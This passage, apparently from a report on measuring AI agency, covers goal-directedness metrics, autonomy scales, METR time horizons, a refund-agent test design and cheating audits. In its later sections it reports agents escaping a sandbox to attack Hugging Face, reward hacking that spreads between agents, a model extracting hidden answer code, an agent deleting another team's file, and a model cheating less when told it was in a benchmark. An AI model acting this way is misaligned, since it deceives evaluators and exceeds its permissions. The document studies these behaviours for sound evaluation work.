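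"Intervention" is probably the better rating for a model trained to act, at least in settings similar to its training, such as editing code and running tests. We can't safely assume the same for an unfamiliar payment system. The row also describes only an LLM. Miehling and colleagues argue that tools, memory and interaction can give a whole system more functional agency than its parts have, so D needs its own rating.

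### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea, but they measure how goal-directed a system is, whereas Orseau and colleagues sort systems into two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), shows how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

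To make the prediction, they consider every level of competence at the goal, from hopeless to perfect. For each level they take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. They then use whichever of these policies, $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$, best predicts the actual policy $\pi$. With $n_D$ options at each decision $D$, the score is

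$$\text{MEG}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Their example is another mouse, which can see whether the cheese is to the left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives each correct move a probability of 0.8, so

$$\text{MEG} = \big(0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2\big) - \log 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

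A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simple policies in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards the cliff. The measure fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the policy was still optimal, because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it.

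They did not test language models, and they explain why the obvious test would fail. If the goal can be any function of the text a model produces, any fixed policy gets the maximum score, because we can always say the model's goal was to write exactly what it wrote. A useful goal has to concern something outside the model's output, such as whether the customer got the money.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

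Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did test language models, with a different idea of goal-directedness. They define it as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model can therefore fail at a task and still be fully goal-directed, if it did as well as its abilities allow. The measure is

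$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best result possible with the model's abilities $c$. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

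The researchers estimated $c$ by giving each model the parts of a task separately. In their simulated world, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is slightly off, so several readings are better than one. One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Another was to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and a third was to build those towers despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined the other three. Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

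Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

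The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. The score also reflects something other than skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation, so longer transcripts were not the main cause of their weaker performance on the full task.

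Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, so the results are for models now well out of date. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. The method will stay useful for longer than the scores, but it works best on tasks that divide neatly into parts.

### Looking inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn may have stopped pursuing the goal or misjudged where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to tell these two explanations apart in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, a text map of a grid and had it navigate to a goal square one move at a time.

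The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model apparently did not rely on a habit such as "go right". When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

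Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction.

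They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% to 75% of squares correctly and placed the walker and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

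This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves would match a slightly inaccurate map by chance. On most kinds of grid, the model's moves also fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one. Most importantly, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the internal activity, the model's choices changed only if they intervened in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text. The causal reading of "the agent wanted to close the ticket" needs this kind of evidence, which is hard to get even for a toy task and a model with public weights.

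### An intervention test for set-up D

The shop can get useful evidence about D without looking inside it by copying the test designs in two recent papers. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line. It takes a task that an agent can complete and changes something the successful strategy relied on, while keeping the objective the same and achievable. The drop in performance measures how badly the agent adapts. Telling the agents about the change reversed a substantial part of the drop, so much of the difficulty was in discovering it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives an agent several groups of tools that do the same job and, partway through the run, changes which group works without telling the agent.

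For D, the shop could set up a copy of its systems with pretend payments. The customer is owed $30 for one broken kettle. The table compares a system that pursues a correct settlement with one that follows a fixed routine of looking up the order, requesting a refund and closing the ticket.

| What the tester changes | Pursues a correct settlement | Follows the routine |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool fails, but a bank-transfer tool works | Pays by transfer | Closes the ticket without paying |
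| The refund tool now reads amounts in cents, and the confirmation shows $0.30 | Pays the remaining $29.70 | Closes the ticket |
| The order record shows that staff have already paid | Pays nothing | Pays a second time |
| Every way of paying fails | Reports the problem and leaves the ticket open | Closes the ticket |
| Only the customer's name and wording change | Pays $30 | Pays $30 |

The change from dollars to cents follows the causal definition most closely, because the same request now has a different effect. The record of an earlier payment is a form of outcome devaluation. The case where every payment fails separates two goals that normally go together, a settled complaint and a closed ticket. The last change shouldn't affect the outcome. If it does, D may be reacting to surface details.

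A script with a few extra rules could pass any one of these tests. But if D passed all of them, and others that nobody had in mind when they built it, its success would be much harder to explain without a goal, as with the ten moves in five contexts.

D's outputs vary, so the shop should repeat each test, perhaps 30 times with D told about the change and 30 times without. Suppose D pays by transfer in 27 of 30 runs when its instructions mention that the refund tool is down, but in only 12 of 30 when it has to find out for itself. D clearly can make transfers, but it uses that ability at a rate of only 12/27, or about 0.44, by analogy with the measure of Everitt and colleagues and counting random behaviour as zero. The shop could then write, "In tests, D usually kept working towards a correct refund when we told it the normal route was blocked, but it often failed to find another route by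 itself."

### Mistakes in attributing goals

Any behaviour fits some goal, as the reward of zero showed. If D closes a ticket without paying, an observer can say that its goal was to save the shop money, and if it pays twice, that its goal was to be generous. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by restricting which outcomes can count as goals. The shop should write down the candidate goals for D before it runs the tests, and it should leave out goals that are too easy, such as sending some reply, which D would achieve every time.

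Even with these precautions, a real goal may be too vague to test. Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), as Arghal and colleagues summarise it, argues that behavioural measures are problematic when goals are coarse or underspecified, and when several agents are involved. "Settle complaints fairly" is a coarse goal. If the shop never decided what was fair, D's decision to refund half the price of a kettle with a small dent may not show whether D is pursuing that goal.

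A second common mistake is to treat weak ability as weak motivation. If D doesn't use the transfer tool, it may have misread the tool's description. Testing each ability separately helps, as long as the separate test isn't also easier in some other way. Telling D that the refund tool is down removes the need to notice the problem, so the score of 0.44 could reflect poor diagnosis instead of a failure to try. Weak ability can also be mistaken for strong motivation. Everitt and colleagues used the number of repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but found that weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop, repeating the same request. If D retries a failed refund forty times, it may be stuck in the same way.

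Finally, the goal may come from the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the tower task when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, though even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed. If a tester writes "find another way if the refund tool fails" in the prompt, the test can't show whether the system would have done so without being told.

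The goal still counts under a functional definition, which allows a goal to come from anyone, but its source affects what the shop can conclude about the model. If D stops closing unpaid tickets once the shop deletes "resolve every case within an hour" from its instructions, the instruction was probably responsible, and the problem is easy to fix. If D keeps closing them under several differently worded instructions, the tendency more likely comes from the model's training or from the harness. Running the same instructions and harness with another company's model would help show which of the two is responsible.

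## Measuring how far a system acts on its own

If the shop put an approval step back into D, D would become C, and its results on the goal-pursuit tests would hardly change. The model would still look for another way to pay when the refund tool failed, but an employee would now have to approve its request before any money was paid. Operational autonomy, which is how far a system carries out a task without a person approving or correcting its steps, therefore needs its own measurement. Many researchers who have tried to measure it, or agency more broadly, use degrees instead of a yes or no.

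### Why many authors prefer degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree because people define it in so many ways that discussions of it easily become confused. The paper compares two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks out the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and looks through the related work by itself. A developer could turn the search engine into the automatic reviewer one feature at a time, and no single feature would clearly mark the change from tool to agent.

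Measuring autonomy by degree also suits the decisions people make. The shop can raise D's refund limit from $30 to $50, or require approval only for customers who have already had two refunds. A yes-or-no verdict would be the same after either change.

However, a contract or a rule usually needs a cut-off, so somebody still has to decide how much autonomy is too much. Wissuchek and Zschech's typology has eight dimensions with ordered levels. They describe a range from passive systems that act only on direct input, through reactive ones with pre-defined responses, to agents that operate independently. This range helps to compare two products, but the shop would still have to decide where to require an approval step.

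### What the main scales measure

Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
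- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

They distinguish autonomy from agency and say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They write that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so the robots are autonomous but "do not have agency". This absolute judgment is odd, because they reject a binary definition of agency. On their own scale, such a robot would more naturally be described as high on directness and low on underspecification.

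Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a different set of four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system operates without outside direction, efficacy is how much it can affect its environment, goal complexity is how elaborate its goals are, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Each system gets a profile with a level for each dimension. The scale of Chan and colleagues has no counterpart to generality, so a system that only handles refunds for kettles could get the same ratings as one that runs the whole shop.

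*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, looks only at the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something risky.
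5. As an observer, the user watches and can at most stop the agent.

This scale is the easiest to apply, because an assessor can often determine the user's role by reading the harness code and the product's settings. It does not measure how difficult or important the work is.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three dimensions of agency as a target for regulation. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and decision habits across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails. A system can be persistent without being rigid. For example, if D tries a bank transfer after the refund tool fails, it keeps pursuing the goal but abandons its usual method.

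### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph would take these measurements from the model's internal activity. For each dimension, developers would train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on multi-step scenarios. One probe, the reader, would give the model a score while it ran. Another would supply a direction $v$ in the space of internal activity, and the system would push the activity $h$ along that direction:

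$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A controller would adjust the strength $\alpha$ until the reader's score reached a target between −1 and 1. The operator would see three "agency sliders" and could set independence low for a system that controls a power grid and higher for a research assistant. This extends work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

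Looking at a model's internals might expose one that behaves well only when observed, which watching behaviour could miss. Boddy and Joseph also want to choose the layers for the intervention by testing where it has the largest causal effect, which partly answers the worry that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. But the sliders are still a proposal, which Boddy and Joseph acknowledge needs empirical validation.

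Two difficulties would remain even if the probes worked. First, the unit of each slider is one standard deviation of the reader's raw score on a calibration set, which Boddy and Joseph expect to make settings comparable between models. It may not, because one standard deviation could mean a larger change of behaviour in a model that varies more. Second, the probes measure only the model, not the harness. C and D share a model, so on the same complaint they would get the same score for independence until one of them had to wait for an employee. A regulator who set limits by slider alone would treat them as equally independent.

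### Set-ups A to D on two scales

The table rates the shop's four systems on the characteristics from Chan and colleagues and on the role of the user, here the shop's staff. The goal-directedness ratings are provisional because only tests could confirm them.

| Set-up | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Role left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
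| A: one reply | Low | Messages only | Low | None | Observer |
| B: fixed script | Low | Messages only | Low | None | Observer |
| C: loop, refunds need approval | High | Messages, but refunds only through an employee | Fairly high | Some | Approver |
| D: loop, no approval | High | Messages and refunds | Fairly high | Some | Observer |

On the four characteristics, D ranks first, C second, and A and B tie for last. By the role left to staff, A, B and D tie at the highest level of autonomy and C ranks last. C is much more capable than B, but it ranks lower on this measure because it is the only system that needs a person's approval for anything.

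Feng and colleagues designed their levels for agents, so applying them to A and B is a stretch. But a manager who asks only "how much does this run without us?" also ignores whether the system is an agent, and would reach the same ranking. The level also depends on who counts as the user. If the customer is the user, C consults the customer about which kettle is broken, and the user's role looks more like a consultant's.

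### Why one total score misleads

Suppose the shop wants a single number, so it scores each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions from 0 to 4 and adds the scores. It applies this invented scoring to two products. One is a refund system that handles only broken kettles and pays up to $30 without human approval. The other is an office assistant that can use email, a browser and the company's accounts, but an employee must approve each action.

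| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund system | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Office assistant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The two totals are equal, but the products can fail in different ways. The refund system may make the same small mistake five hundred times over a weekend, so the shop needs a daily cap on payments. The office assistant could make a far more damaging mistake, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger, but only if the employee fails to notice, so the shop should worry about how many approvals one person has to review in a day.

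Weighting the dimensions doesn't help much, because the ranking depends on the weights. The refund system leads 12 to 9 if autonomy counts double, but the office assistant leads 11 to 9 if generality does. Adding up levels also assumes that each step is worth the same amount, which an ordered scale doesn't establish. Nor can a sum show how the dimensions affect each other. Removing the office assistant's approval step would raise its autonomy from 1 to 4 and add three points to its total. Any product would gain three points from the same rise in autonomy, even though removing the step is more dangerous the more a product can reach. The shop should use the profile without adding up a total.

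### Capability, permission and use

A statement such as "this agent can work alone for a week" could describe what the system can do, what its settings allow, or what people have it do. Researchers measure these in different ways, and the results can differ widely.

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, introduced by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, inside a harness, and timed people on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

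$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the right-hand side is zero. Suppose a model has even odds of completing a 40-hour task, and halving a task's length doubles those odds. The odds are then 2 to 1 at 20 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 10 hours. Its 50% horizon is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is 10 hours, so a headline that leaves out the percentage could give either number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports both horizons, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

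In the 2025 paper, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. The technology journalist Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

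Individual figures are less certain than the trend. When it released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) warned that the suite had relatively few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in early March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

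A time horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, and the model may take much less time. It is also easy to misread as a measure of independence. It doesn't measure whether anybody would let the model work unsupervised, and few companies would do so at a 50% success rate. Boddy and Joseph list time horizons among the benchmarks that mix up intelligence and agency, and their criticism is fair when time horizons are used to rank products by autonomy.

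The 2025 AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of how much products are permitted to do on their own. It documents 30 deployed agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Using the five user roles, it places browser agents near the top of the scale and chat assistants lower. Many products let the customer choose the level, so a level describes a particular configuration rather than the product as a whole.

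A system's written permissions can also differ from the ones enforced. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped a sandbox meant to keep them offline and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An assessor who had read only the test's rules would have recorded that the agents had no internet access.

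Data on use come mainly from companies that run agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* measured how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

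Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on METR's tasks in January 2026, had a horizon of about five hours. METR counts an expert's time and Anthropic counts the agent's, so this figure doesn't show that users were holding back a model that could run for five hours. But the typical figure of 45 seconds shows that most use was far below the limit of what the models could do. These data are almost a year old and cover one company's product, and the longest stretches have probably grown since.

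The shop needs all of these measurements to compare C and D. The two systems have the same capability, because they share a model and tools, but D has permission to pay without approval. If the staff switch D on only during office hours and read every ticket as it closes, D's use is much closer to C's than you would expect from its settings.

### What an evaluation counts

A single figure reported for "the model" usually measures the model in a particular harness. Most of METR's early results came from the same harness, but METR modified it slightly for OpenAI's o1 models. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own harness. If a harness cuts off long transcripts or automatically retries failed tool calls, part of the result is due to the harness, and a buyer who uses the same model in a different one may get a different result.

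An agent's behaviour can depend more on the other agents around it than on its harness. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because Vaid varied what agents saw, the experiments are better evidence of cause than a record of teams at work would be. A cheating rate measured on a lone agent evidently doesn't predict the rate in a team with a shared record.

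The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an intervention. Suppose C handles 100 complaints. Employees approve 70 refunds unchanged, refuse 5, and answer a question from C in 10 other cases. The remaining 15 involve no employee. If every contact with an employee counts, C worked without intervention in 15% of cases. If approvals that changed nothing don't count, the figure is 85%. If only refusals count, it is 95%. Someone selling C would probably choose a different definition from someone auditing it.

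### Making "cheating" observable

Evaluators define cheating by actions they can find in a log. The three definitions below differ, but none requires an intention to deceive. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts actions that go outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. NIST has a narrower category, solution contamination, for agents that solve a task with information they weren't supposed to have.

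To detect cheating, UK AISI has a language model read each run's full record of reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST adds human review of every case it reports, which removes false alarms but can't recover cheating that the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this judgement by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. This measures only how often agents take the planted shortcuts, and an agent could still find others.

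Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Among the 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

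A difference as large as that between 0.8% and 62.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences may be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%, which would understate the risk for a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

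Gray Swan also defines cheating fairly broadly, including tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Under METR's definition, this would count only if the task had ruled it out. If D closes unpaid tickets to meet its one-hour target, Gray Swan's definition would probably cover that, while METR's would do so only if the shop had forbidden it.

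The prompt can change the rate of cheating as much as the definition does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Part of the gap may arise because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. The two studies also used different models and audited them differently.

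Even a neutral sentence can change how often a model cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative test from November 2026 in which a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The paper also reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark still in development, while Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both models. Both results could be right, since the tasks differ, so Gray Swan's 4.1% shouldn't be read as Opus 5.5's cheating rate in general.

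The way evaluators score cheating affects how capable a model appears. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness, and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those runs. Counting cheated passes as successes overstates the length of the tasks a model can do, while counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have been able to complete the task without the shortcut. The safest course is to publish both results.

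### What an evaluation report must state

A team needs more than the model's name and the score to repeat an evaluation. The table gives an example for a hypothetical test of D.

| What to state | Entry for D |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does D close a ticket without paying what it owes or reporting the problem? |
| System tested | Model version, full instructions, tools, harness version, memory settings, and limits on steps and cost; one agent working alone |
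| Exact prompts | All of them, including any sentence that mentions a test or forbids shortcuts |
| Enforced permissions | Test copy of the shop's systems; refunds up to $30 without approval; no internet access, checked by trying to connect |
| People involved | No staff could step in; a script played the customer and answered one question per case |
| What counts as an intervention | Any approval, refusal, correction or answer from staff, with a separate count for each |
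| Tasks | 20 complaints, written by two employees who had not seen D's earlier results |
| Runs and averaging | 10 runs of each complaint; the result is a share of all 200 runs |
| How cases were detected | Payment records and ticket status, then human review of every flagged run and 40 others |
| Result | 14 of 200 runs (7%), 9 of them on the same complaint |
| Treatment of those runs | Failures in the main score; the report also gives the score with them counted as successes |
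| Date and interests | Date of the runs, who paid for them, and who could change the text before publication |

The last entry is easy to forget. METR disclosed that it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Such arrangements don't make a result wrong, but readers can take them into account only if the report mentions them.

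Publishing a test in full also risks putting it in training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to avoid this, so another team can check its published results but can't run the same test. Efroni released all of the environments and records of the runs, so anyone can repeat that work, but a developer could also train a model on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the complete record for a few sample tasks and the results for each scenario, and to let an independent team run the private tasks under supervision. If that isn't possible, the report should state which parts of the result outsiders can't check.

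## Judging the claim that a system is, or is not, a real agent

A good test report can establish that D pays refunds without approval and usually tries another route when a payment tool fails. It won't settle a disagreement between a salesperson who calls D "a true autonomous agent" and a critic who says D is only statistics and doesn't do anything. Both make ontological claims and rely on some account of what agency requires, usually without naming it. We can check such a claim by finding out which account it depends on, why anyone would accept that account, and what it implies for a system like D.

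### Two problems and two kinds of evidence

AI researchers mostly don't check whether a system is a real agent. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that Russell and Norvig's textbook defines the whole field as the study of agents that perceive and act, but never argues that artificial systems can act at all. Researchers are much warier of saying that a system is intelligent or understands anything. Wong suspects this difference is a historical accident, and that John Searle's well-known argument that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't understanding may have made researchers careful about the word "understanding" but not about "agent".

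The complaint is only partly fair. Russell and Norvig stipulate what they mean by "agent", and a stipulation needs no defence until someone draws a conclusion that goes beyond it. An engineer may call D an agent in their sense, but a manager who then infers that D must have had reasons for closing a ticket is assuming something that isn't in the definition.

Wong separates the problem of action from the problem of agenthood. The problem of action is to distinguish what a system does from what merely happens to it, such as a patient's leg kicking when a doctor taps the knee. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have rarely discussed agenthood, because nobody seriously doubted that healthy adults can act. With D we have to start with agenthood, because asking whether D closed the ticket on purpose makes sense only if D can do things on purpose.

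An assessor can look for evidence of agency in a system's architecture or in its behaviour. People who study architecture tend to be biased against systems built differently from humans and animals, because they start from human or animal bodies, while those who study behaviour tend to attribute agency too readily. Heider and Simmel found in a 1944 experiment that people see agency even in simple shapes moving on a screen. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence, and that we would withdraw a judgement of agency based on behaviour if we found nothing inside the system that could plausibly support it.

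### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a demanding architectural test. They begin with what most definitions have in common, which is that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They then set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
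- **Normativity:** because the system has to sustain itself, some outcomes are good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does, and regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its own parts and the membrane around them. Sugar keeps this process going and certain poisons break it down, so sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching. The bacterium also changes course to reach the sugar. The asymmetry condition excludes cases where a living being benefits without acting, as a hospital patient does when a nurse cares for them.

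This account is attractive because it explains where goals come from. Any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer has to ask the householder what a thermostat is for. The observer can say what a bacterium's goal is without asking anyone.

Barandiaran and Almendros judge that an LLM fails the condition of individuality because people build and maintain it. It fails normativity because developers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and nothing is at stake for the model when it goes wrong. It partly fails asymmetry because it reacts to prompts, but Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a system with memory, planning and tools can steer itself to some extent, since its outputs shape its later inputs. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks".

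They support the verdict on normativity by observing that models can often find their own mistakes when asked, but never "realize" them otherwise. This evidence is now dated, because Zhu and colleagues found that most of the benefit of training a small model to act was in recovering from errors that nobody had pointed out. Still, recovering from an error doesn't show that the error was bad *for the model*, so their finding doesn't undermine the condition itself.

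The best reply is that the account makes self-maintenance necessary for agency without showing that nothing else would suffice. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a functionalist, who defines the mind by how a system processes representations of the world, can readily count LLMs as agents. They reject that approach because they think it misses the difference between reaching for a bicycle and being blown towards it by the wind. But a functionalist can also draw this distinction by asking whether a representation of the bicycle produced the movement.

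### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A more familiar requirement is that an agent must have real mental states. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi defended this view at a symposium held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO on 22 May 2026. Hattiangadi holds that LLMs reproduce patterns in text but have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. On this view, behaving like an agent doesn't show that a system has the capacities that make agency possible, and greater intelligence wouldn't automatically bring agency. The computer scientist Audrey Durand raised a related worry, that people take similar behaviour as a sign that humans and AI systems work in similar ways.

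Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues for the same conclusion as Hattiangadi under two rival theories of mind. Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour, while representationalists look for internal states that stand for things in the world. Semler argues that existing AI systems have no mental states on either theory, but thinks that an AI system could in principle be an agent, and even a moral one.

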